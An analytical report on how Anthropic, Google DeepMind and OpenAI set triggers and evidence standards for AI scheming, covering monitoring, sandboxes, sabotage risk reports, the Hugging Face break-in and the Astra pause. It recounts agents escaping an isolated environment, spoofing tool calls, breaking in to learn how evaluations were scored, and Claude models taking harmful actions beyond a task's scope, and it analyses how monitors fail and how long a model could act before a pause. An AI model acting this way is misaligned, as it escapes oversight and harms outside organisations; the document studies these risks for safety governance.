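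The company's own plans at that stage include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people or models. It would also study its models' internal workings and publish Risk Reports with at least one outside reviewer. The logs would make slow sabotage much harder to hide, provided the AI systems reading them do not share the faults of the systems they check.

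Anthropic's answer to the fifth question has become weaker. The company still promises to delay development or deployment, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated research, and only under certain conditions concerning its competitors. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If a model met only the description of a sabotage risk, the policy would require Anthropic to publish its account of the danger but not to stop.

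### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed safeguards against misaligned models. But its categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards had no thresholds, so a finding about deception alone would not clearly have made those safeguards compulsory. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it had decided that the framework was not enough. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

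OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes part of the replacement. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

Because the requirement does not depend on a test score, a model cannot avoid it by sandbagging. The requirement also partly addresses the objection by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy. A developer that documents each run will already have a record of its choices when an inability argument expires.

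卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the guidelines in detail. The safety case should cover three layers:

- In alignment training, staff and automated tools review the data and repair tasks that reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- In containment, the company hardens the sandboxes and the research systems around them, and keeps records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
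- In monitoring, the system should catch known kinds of misaligned behaviour, and each high-priority alert has a deadline. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Another staff member then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately begin its plan for pausing all affected runs.

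These are the most definite consequences that any of the three companies has proposed for missing or failed evidence. However, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and describes the guidelines as initial, and 卜淑情 reported that the company was still putting them into practice. The guidelines set no pass mark for the safety case, so reviewers have to decide for themselves how much evidence of alignment is enough.

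The guidelines also concern training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal requirements, covers internal use only when a model might circumvent oversight.

| Policy | Replacement evidence for scheming | If the evidence is missing |
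|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Level 1: monitoring that passes a control evaluation. Level 2: none | The company may put deployment or development on hold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A residual risk assessment, which may rest on safeguards or on propensities | No external release or high-risk internal use; development may continue |
| Anthropic, 2025 | An affirmative case about misaligned goals | No training or deployment |
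| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A strong argument against catastrophic sabotage, as a recommendation to the industry | A published account of the risk; no automatic delay |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A safety case for each frontier reinforcement learning run | Any senior reviewer can stop the run |

### How much each kind of evidence can support

All three companies draw on the same few kinds of evidence. Limits on the model's access are the easiest to check, and they do not depend on the model being honest. But a safety case built on these limits still relies on an inability argument, namely that the model cannot hack its way past them.

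Monitoring lets a company give a model more freedom, but its value depends on what the company does after an alert. Suppose a model attempts 20 separate acts of sabotage and a monitor has a 95 percent chance of catching each one. If the company only blocks the attempts it catches and keeps the model running, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the company instead shuts the model down at the first alert, sabotage succeeds only if the same monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 5 percent chance. A commitment to monitoring that doesn't specify the response therefore leaves out most of the protection.

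Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour. That is probably soon enough to interrupt a slow campaign to corrupt research, but it may be far too late to stop a model from copying its weights. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which gives a company under pressure a reason to monitor less.

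Propensity evidence can come from staged tests or from records of real work. Records have an advantage, since a model has less reason to suspect a test when it is doing an ordinary job. But they are only as good as the monitoring behind them. If a company finds no sabotage in n tasks, and its monitor would notice a fraction d of any sabotage that occurred, the earlier upper limit of roughly 3/n on the true rate becomes:

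Upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If a monitor that catches half of all sabotage finds none in a million tasks, the upper limit on the sabotage rate is about 6 in a million. If the monitor catches only 1 percent, the limit rises to 300 in a million. The estimate also assumes that future work will resemble past work, but a scheming model might wait for an unusually good opportunity.

Studying a model's internals could help with both problems, because it does not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. However, developers have to train such detectors on examples of misbehaviour, many of which will probably be staged, and real scheming might not produce the same internal patterns. A developer can check its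 methods by giving a model a hidden goal and asking auditors to find it. Anthropic plans to test its auditing methods with adversarial red-teaming.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps less when their weaknesses overlap. Suppose a monitor misses 10 percent of attempts and the limits on access fail 10 percent of the time. Both fail together 1 percent of the time if the failures are independent, but they could fail together up to 10 percent of the time if the same skill defeats both. Independence is doubtful for scheming, because a model that understands its surroundings well may be better at recognising a staged test, predicting what a monitor will flag and finding a gap in its permissions.

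### How long monitoring stays reliable

Visible reasoning supports several of these safeguards. Monitors read it for signs of a plan, testers to find out why a model behaved well, and researchers checking for sandbagging for evidence that a model held back. If it becomes less informative, all of this evidence weakens at about the same time.

According to AISI's report of December 2026, newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when testers ask them to. A monitor may therefore have nothing to read, or what it reads may mislead it.

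AISI's sandbox test suggests that watching what a model does, the obvious alternative to reading what it writes, is also becoming less reliable. The models were instructed to escape, so the test doesn't show whether they would try on their own. It is still the right kind of test for judging a safeguard, which has to work even if the model is trying to defeat it. AISI concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

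Monitoring may still work, because the sandboxes in that test were weak and a company can combine records of actions with written reasoning, internal detectors and human review. But the argument that a monitor would catch scheming has an expiry date, like the argument that a model cannot scheme, and a developer can miss either one.

Suppose a company tests its models every six months. The models become able to scheme in month 8, and their written reasoning stops being a reliable guide in month 14. The test in month 12 shows that the inability argument has failed, so the company switches to monitoring the models' written reasoning, which passes its control evaluation. The test in month 18 shows that monitoring has failed too. By then the company has relied on an expired argument for eight months in total, from month 8 to month 12 and from month 14 to month 18.

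An alert threshold for the monitor would reduce that gap. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework would have provided one, because Google DeepMind planned to set alert thresholds for its Critical Capability Levels, which included Level 2. Level 2 is no longer in the framework, so nothing in it marks the point at which monitoring stops working. OpenAI's rule that a newly discovered problem should lead to a pause is valuable, but it takes effect only after someone finds the problem.

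A developer could base such a threshold on the kind of measurement AISI has made. It could estimate how long a skilled person would need to plan the simplest damaging act of sabotage, then track the length of tasks its models can complete without writing anything down. If the plan would take a person two hours, a model that can complete 40-minute tasks this way has a third of what it needs, and the developer might set the alert at one hour. The comparison would be rough because maths problems differ from sabotage, but it would warn the developer before its monitor failed.

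### Whether a developer can specify the evidence in advance

The companies defend their vague wording mainly by saying that the science does not exist yet. Anthropic applies this reasoning to protections as well as tests. Earlier editions of its policy listed controls for each safety level, but it found such lists "overly rigid" for future models.

OpenAI reports a similar lesson in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed, and it concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A commitment written a year earlier would probably have named the evaluations that missed those failures, and the model might have passed them.

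A detailed promise can also do harm once it is outdated. If Google DeepMind had promised in 2025 that monitoring the chain of thought would always be enough at Level 1, it could have kept that promise even as the reasoning became less informative. Specifying the wrong evidence may discourage a company from looking for better evidence, because it can comply without it.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues instead that companies' typical promise to proceed once they have reduced risk "to an acceptable level" is tautological, because nobody has defined "acceptable". A company can therefore pause and resume without meeting any standard it set beforehand. The nearest solution the post identifies is a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to set a higher bar for resuming work than for pausing it. But that proposal does not define adequate protection for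 each capability either, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has said that doing so needs more research.

The post finds one exception, the security of model weights. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker a company should be able to keep out. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to these levels in their policies. Google DeepMind adopts the levels' goals without binding itself to RAND's list of concrete measures, so it can update its methods as attacks change and still be held to the same standard.

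Developers could treat scheming in the same way. A commitment could require the safeguard to withstand a red team that has a specified level of skill, full knowledge of the defences and a stated number of attempts. It could leave open whether the safeguard is a monitor, a sandbox or a detector of internal activity. The control evaluation in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework came close to this and lacked mainly the numbers. The approach will stop working when models become better attackers than any red team, and a developer could also state that limit in advance.

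Evidence that a model is trustworthy is much harder to specify. Nobody knows what combination of behavioural tests and study of a capable model's internals would justify relying on its good intentions. A pass mark set today would probably be wrong, so the companies' caution on this point is justified.

The immaturity of the science does not justify leaving open what happens if the evidence is missing. A developer can promise, without any new science, to keep a model away from research code, security systems and the training of its successors until the evidence exists. Such a default matters most while the science is immature, because the evidence is then most likely to be missing when a model reaches the trigger.

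## What happened when models came near the triggers

Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had to judge whether a model had reached a written threshold. Anthropic never declared that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, although it twice admitted it was less sure than before. As of August 2026, Google DeepMind had not placed any Gemini model at any of its levels for deception. OpenAI had no threshold for deception when its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A few weeks later, it paused work on a model that might have reached its threshold for hacking.

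### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's 2025 policy barred it from training or deploying a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work unless it had first made a case about misaligned goals. As practice, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, a model it had judged to be below that threshold. It finished the report in October 2025 and asked METR to review it.

Anthropic added a simpler trigger with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It promised to write a sabotage report for "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", wording that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 repeats. This trigger was simpler because staff can usually tell whether a new model is more capable than the last one, while they had no agreed way to tell whether it could replace a junior colleague.

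Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to place it below the research threshold. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Even if the 16 were a random sample, that result is compatible with about 17 percent of all staff thinking otherwise. Anthropic admitted that its judgement was less certain than for any earlier model and that it had become difficult to clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

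So the company neither declared the threshold crossed nor said outright that it could no longer rule out a crossing. The policy left little room for that position, because it treated the threshold as crossed unless staff could make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from it. A company that finds it difficult to clearly rule out a crossing has arguably failed to make that case.

Anthropic did much of what crossing the entry-level researcher threshold would have required, because an earlier promise obliged it to write a sabotage report. It published the report on 10 February, after it had released Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced the threshold, so nobody had to settle whether the model had reached it.

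Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 considers eight ways in which a model could prepare the ground for a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or quietly underperforming at safety research. The company made four general claims against all of them:

1. Its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
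2. Its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. The model was limited in its ability to reason opaquely and to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would find ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

The argument still relied mostly on the model's inability to scheme. The first two claims concern the model's goals and the last two its abilities, but the second depends on the third, because an assessment that finds no hidden goals proves little if the model can hide them. If the model could scheme well, only the first claim would still hold, and Anthropic's strongest wording for that claim was "relatively unlikely".

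METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It agreed or mostly agreed with the first, second and fourth claims. Its verdict on the third, that the model could not hide its goals, was "Uncertain".

METR had two major objections. One was that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and that it still sometimes cheated on tasks. The other was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR doubted that a small staff survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability. It also wanted falsifiable predictions about long tasks, and it noted that Anthropic had not used further training to draw out the model's ability to obscure its reasoning.

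The SHADE-Arena result shows how hard it was to set that upper limit. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models when testers told it to try. Anthropic called the result concerning but did not think it undermined the report's conclusions. It treated the score as an approximate upper bound because the model had a fully hidden scratchpad. METR expected that more training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered errors.

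Anthropic included something close to an expiry condition. It listed the claims that would have to remain true for its assessment to cover later models, much as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had wanted. METR proposed adding the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards.

METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. This reasoning was sensible given what anyone knew in March. But in August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test in January, a month before the sabotage report. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.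 A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

The January break-in happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's remark about public use. But the absence of known incidents is weak evidence until someone has searched the records properly, and Anthropic had not yet done so when METR wrote its review.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next full assessment on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The most capable was an unreleased system called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic's sabotage trigger describes these conditions of reliance and access. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low",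 and attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had broken into real systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the evidence comes from tests in which the models were poor at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to misbehave.

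The rest of the argument divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind:

Risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The formula Balesni and colleagues proposed in 2024 had a separate factor for whether a model can scheme. Here that ability has no factor of its own, but it affects at least two of the three factors. A model with strong covert abilities is more likely to have undetected misaligned goals and to get past monitoring.

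To use invented numbers, suppose Anthropic puts the chance of undetected misalignment at 1 percent and expects safeguards to miss 10 percent of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1 percent of the harm the model could do. If the model is better at hiding than Anthropic thought, the figures might be 5 percent and 50 percent, which would raise the expected harm to 2.5 percent, or 25 times as much. Anthropic says that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false, and the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

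Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but he points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise. He rejects Anthropic's claim that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown, widespread misalignment, because he sees little reason to expect that the company has contained misalignment it failed to detect. That objection seems right for safeguards that rely on noticing bad behaviour, but it is weaker for limits on access, which work even if nobody has noticed a problem.

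METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

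The other judgement concerned automated research, where the threshold was by then a doubling of the normal pace of AI progress. Anthropic said in its public report that models had not reached this threshold, though it was less confident than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the private version. The public text says AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private text adds that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

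METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold.

METR separately assessed Anthropic's rate of progress in October. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made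 them about 12 times faster at their own work, which shows that personal productivity can increase much more than a company's rate of progress.

When estimates are this uncertain, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how the trigger is worded. Anthropic's threshold is met only if the company observes or expects a doubling, so a model with a best estimate of 1.97 falls below it. The same estimate would put the model above the threshold under a "cannot rule out" standard. Setting the threshold at an exact number made the disagreement between METR and Anthropic visible, even though the measurement was still inexact. They could argue about 1.97 and 2 in a way that nobody could argue about "substantially accelerating".

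Anthropic's recommended evidence for models that automate research no longer includes tests showing that a model cannot commit sabotage. Because Anthropic judged that its models were below the research threshold, it could still argue that they were incapable of sabotage, the kind of argument its August case depended on. There is no evidence that Anthropic made the judgement for that reason, and METR agreed with its conclusion about the risk.

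METR's access differed greatly from one review to the next.

| Review | What METR could use | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic withheld five passages from the public; METR said they had little influence on its conclusions |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions |
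| November 2026, AI research | The private report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews | METR did not try the unreleased models; Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had the least information for its October review, which dealt most directly with scheming. In November it had much more, but about how fast research was moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted evidence to protect information that could help competitors go faster. Protecting that information is reasonable, and arguably good for safety too, but readers still have to take METR's word on whether a trigger had been reached.

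### Google DeepMind's Gemini models

Google DeepMind has given the clearest answers, all negative. But its findings for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and its most capable models in August were not equally strong.

When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, its framework described the instrumental reasoning levels as illustrations and would not have obliged the company to do anything even if a result had been positive. Of the three results, only the August one tested a commitment on scheming that was in force, because it came after version 3.1 of the framework had put the tracked level into effect. The company judged that the condition had not been met, so the commitment required nothing further.

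A negative finding is also harder to check than a positive one. If Google DeepMind announced that a model had reached the tracked level, outsiders could look for the residual risk assessment that the framework then requires. After a negative finding, they can only ask how close the model came and how hard the testers tried.

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has relied most openly on the argument that its models are unable to scheme effectively. It responded to the finding that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes deceived strategically by saying that the model lacked the skill to do severe harm that way. The trigger is supposed to end the use of this argument.

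Google also took part in an outside pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this assessment and the risk that these agents might set up a rogue deployment, meaning that they would operate without the company's authority. This kind of assessment covers the tools and permissions around a model, which Google DeepMind's tests of the model alone had left out.

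### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

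Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, reconstructed what had happened. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a summary by the research group MINT, reports their finding that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help read some 1,300 very long transcripts, but it repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and was too confident. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

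Nobody had been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In effect, OpenAI had relied on an unwritten inability argument, because staff decided how closely to watch the model based on how capable they thought it was. No document stated that belief or the test behind it, so nobody had to defend it and no result could show that it had expired.

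A trigger based on access could have avoided this mistake. OpenAI could have followed a rule such as "any large group of agents that can run code must have a live monitor" without correctly estimating the model's hacking skill. Such a rule might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents might have done a lot before anyone responded to an alert.

OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August, it has also applied the system to every use of its then-unreleased Astra model with tools. The rule on Sol is clear, but it repeats part of the original weakness because OpenAI still has to estimate how capable a new model is before it knows whether the rule applies. A model that it underestimates could again go unmonitored.

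### Why a break-in does not prove scheming

Scheming requires hidden, unintended goals as well as planning. The Hugging Face agents clearly planned over several steps, but the evidence on concealment is mixed. They communicated in ways OpenAI had not sanctioned, and at least 96 transcripts contained successful "tool-call spoofing", apparently the forging of calls to software tools. METR judged that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. That is a bad motive, but it is closely tied to their assigned task and does not reveal a lasting aim they were hiding from OpenAI.

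Anthropic's incidents show that judging a model's behavior depends heavily on what the model believed. In the four break-ins during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed what it had been told, it may have thought it was doing exactly what the testers wanted.

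Testers at the UK's AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, about 21 percent, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

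Both faults are forms of misalignment, and neither requires a hidden plan. According to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that explanation.

The break-ins seriously weaken the case for harm inability, the claim that a model is too weak to do serious damage. A group of agents that can find an unknown flaw, escape from a test environment and enter another company's production systems can do at least part of what serious harm would require. A developer can no longer assume that such agents are harmless without safeguards, whatever their motives were in this case. The break-ins do not show whether the agents could also hide a long campaign from competent overseers, because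 the models were not monitored.

### The Astra pause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework set a critical threshold for hacking and committed the company to halting development of any model that reached it until adequate safeguards had been specified. In August 2026, the company concluded that Astra might have reached that threshold. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for release, put its largest training run on hold, and announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework.

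In July, OpenAI had descriptions of deception but no thresholds for it, and it left a dangerous model unwatched. Its hacking threshold, by contrast, had a consequence attached, and OpenAI stopped work when a model might have crossed it. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof, as a commitment must require if testing is uncertain.

But the two cases differ in more than the text. By August, OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company, and everyone at OpenAI knew that its estimates of capability could be badly wrong. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave another reason. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported Altman saying that training had slowed because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The framework had no threshold for misalignment. OpenAI might have paused Astra without any written trigger, or ignored the trigger in a calmer month.

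OpenAI had already stopped using a model once without a published rule requiring it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz describes how the company took a misaligned internal model offline for a time to build new safeguards, and praises the decision. Discretion can therefore produce the right decision if someone notices the problem. With Astra, there was a published rule, and outsiders could at least compare the pause with it. They could see that OpenAI had acted at the critical level, and ask why two weeks was long enough when the framework had not specified which safeguards would be adequate at that level.

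## Who can waive or rewrite a commitment, and what the law adds

When OpenAI explained in August 2026 why it had paused work on Astra, it also announced that it would change the framework behind the pause. It was free to do so because a company that makes a voluntary commitment usually decides what the words mean, whether a model has met the conditions, and when to change the text.

### Three ways out

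Some commitments fail to bind because they are too vague. Google DeepMind's trigger for AI research once gave a doubling of the pace of progress as its example, but now requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating". An outsider with perfect data could confirm that the pace had doubled, but not that an acceleration was substantial.

Other commitments fail because the company itself decides whether it has met them. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to argue convincingly that a model was far enough below each threshold, and for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also decided whether the argument was convincing enough.

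A company can also rewrite a commitment before having to apply it. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research to exclude cases in which AI merely keeps progress from slowing down. In its next Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic judged them to be below the threshold. Nothing suggests that it made the change to get that result. It published the revision with an explanation, and said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Still, this was the policy's fifth edition in less than five months, and the third of those five to define or redefine the threshold.

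A notice period might stop a company from loosening a threshold for a model it is about to judge. A looser threshold could apply only to models whose training began at least three months after the change was published, while a stricter one could take effect at once. The company could still correct mistakes for later models. More precise wording would not solve the problem, because a company can replace a precise threshold as easily as a vague one.

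### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The officer settles questions about what the policy means.

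Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides whether to accept the remaining risk. At all three companies, the people who decide whether the evidence justifies a pause are also accountable for its cost.

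Anthropic's judgement of whether its models have passed the threshold for automated research has especially wide effects, because two other commitments depend on it. Anthropic promises to delay development only for models past that threshold, which it calls "highly capable". It also automatically requires outside review only for Risk Reports that cover such models, and only if the public version leaves out important information. Its decision in August that its models had not reached the threshold therefore meant that neither the delay nor the review was compulsory. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway.

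Anthropic has accepted some checks on this discretion. The trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, although before July 2026 the policy entitled everyone with regular clearance to receive it.

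About once a year, an outside party also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover the substance of Anthropic's decisions, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a report on time without checking whether their judgment of the model was correct.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

A company may also want to waive a commitment because a competitor has not made one. Karnofsky discussed escape clauses for voluntary commitments in his 2024 primer, and each of the three companies has kept some freedom of this kind.

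*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic's clause has broadened over time. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

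Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it might relax if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in certain circumstances, which Anthropic lists in Appendix A of the policy:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead.
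- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, and will delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises to delay leave a large gap, because neither applies if a single competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. A company is also most tempted to hurry in that situation. If Anthropic then relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

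OpenAI's clause has more conditions. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider the security and safeguards of similar models when it judges its own.

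Such comparisons make more sense for weapons advice than for scheming. A terrorist needs only one unprotected model, so if two competitors already offer one, a third company's safeguards achieve little. But each company's scheming model adds a separate danger. If three companies each run a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe through sabotage, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. If one company stops, the risk falls to about 2 percent, even if the other two change nothing.

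Anthropic has a broader argument that does cover scheming. It argues that if responsible developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the responsible ones will lose their ability to do safety research. That could outweigh the reduction from 3 percent to 2 percent if Anthropic's presence makes its competitors' models much safer, but nobody has measured whether it does.

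### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic, the first company to publish a policy of if-then commitments, replaced most of its commitments with recommendations to the industry on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky had done the most to popularise such commitments, and according to Williams and Freund, he also led the work on the new version of the policy.

Anthropic said the old policy had achieved some of its aims. It had led the company to build better safeguards against weapons misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and that had mostly not happened.

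One reason was what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

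Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and the difficulty of meeting its higher standards alone. RAND had described the highest security level it defined, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund report as a further reason that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring very costly safeguards or a pause.

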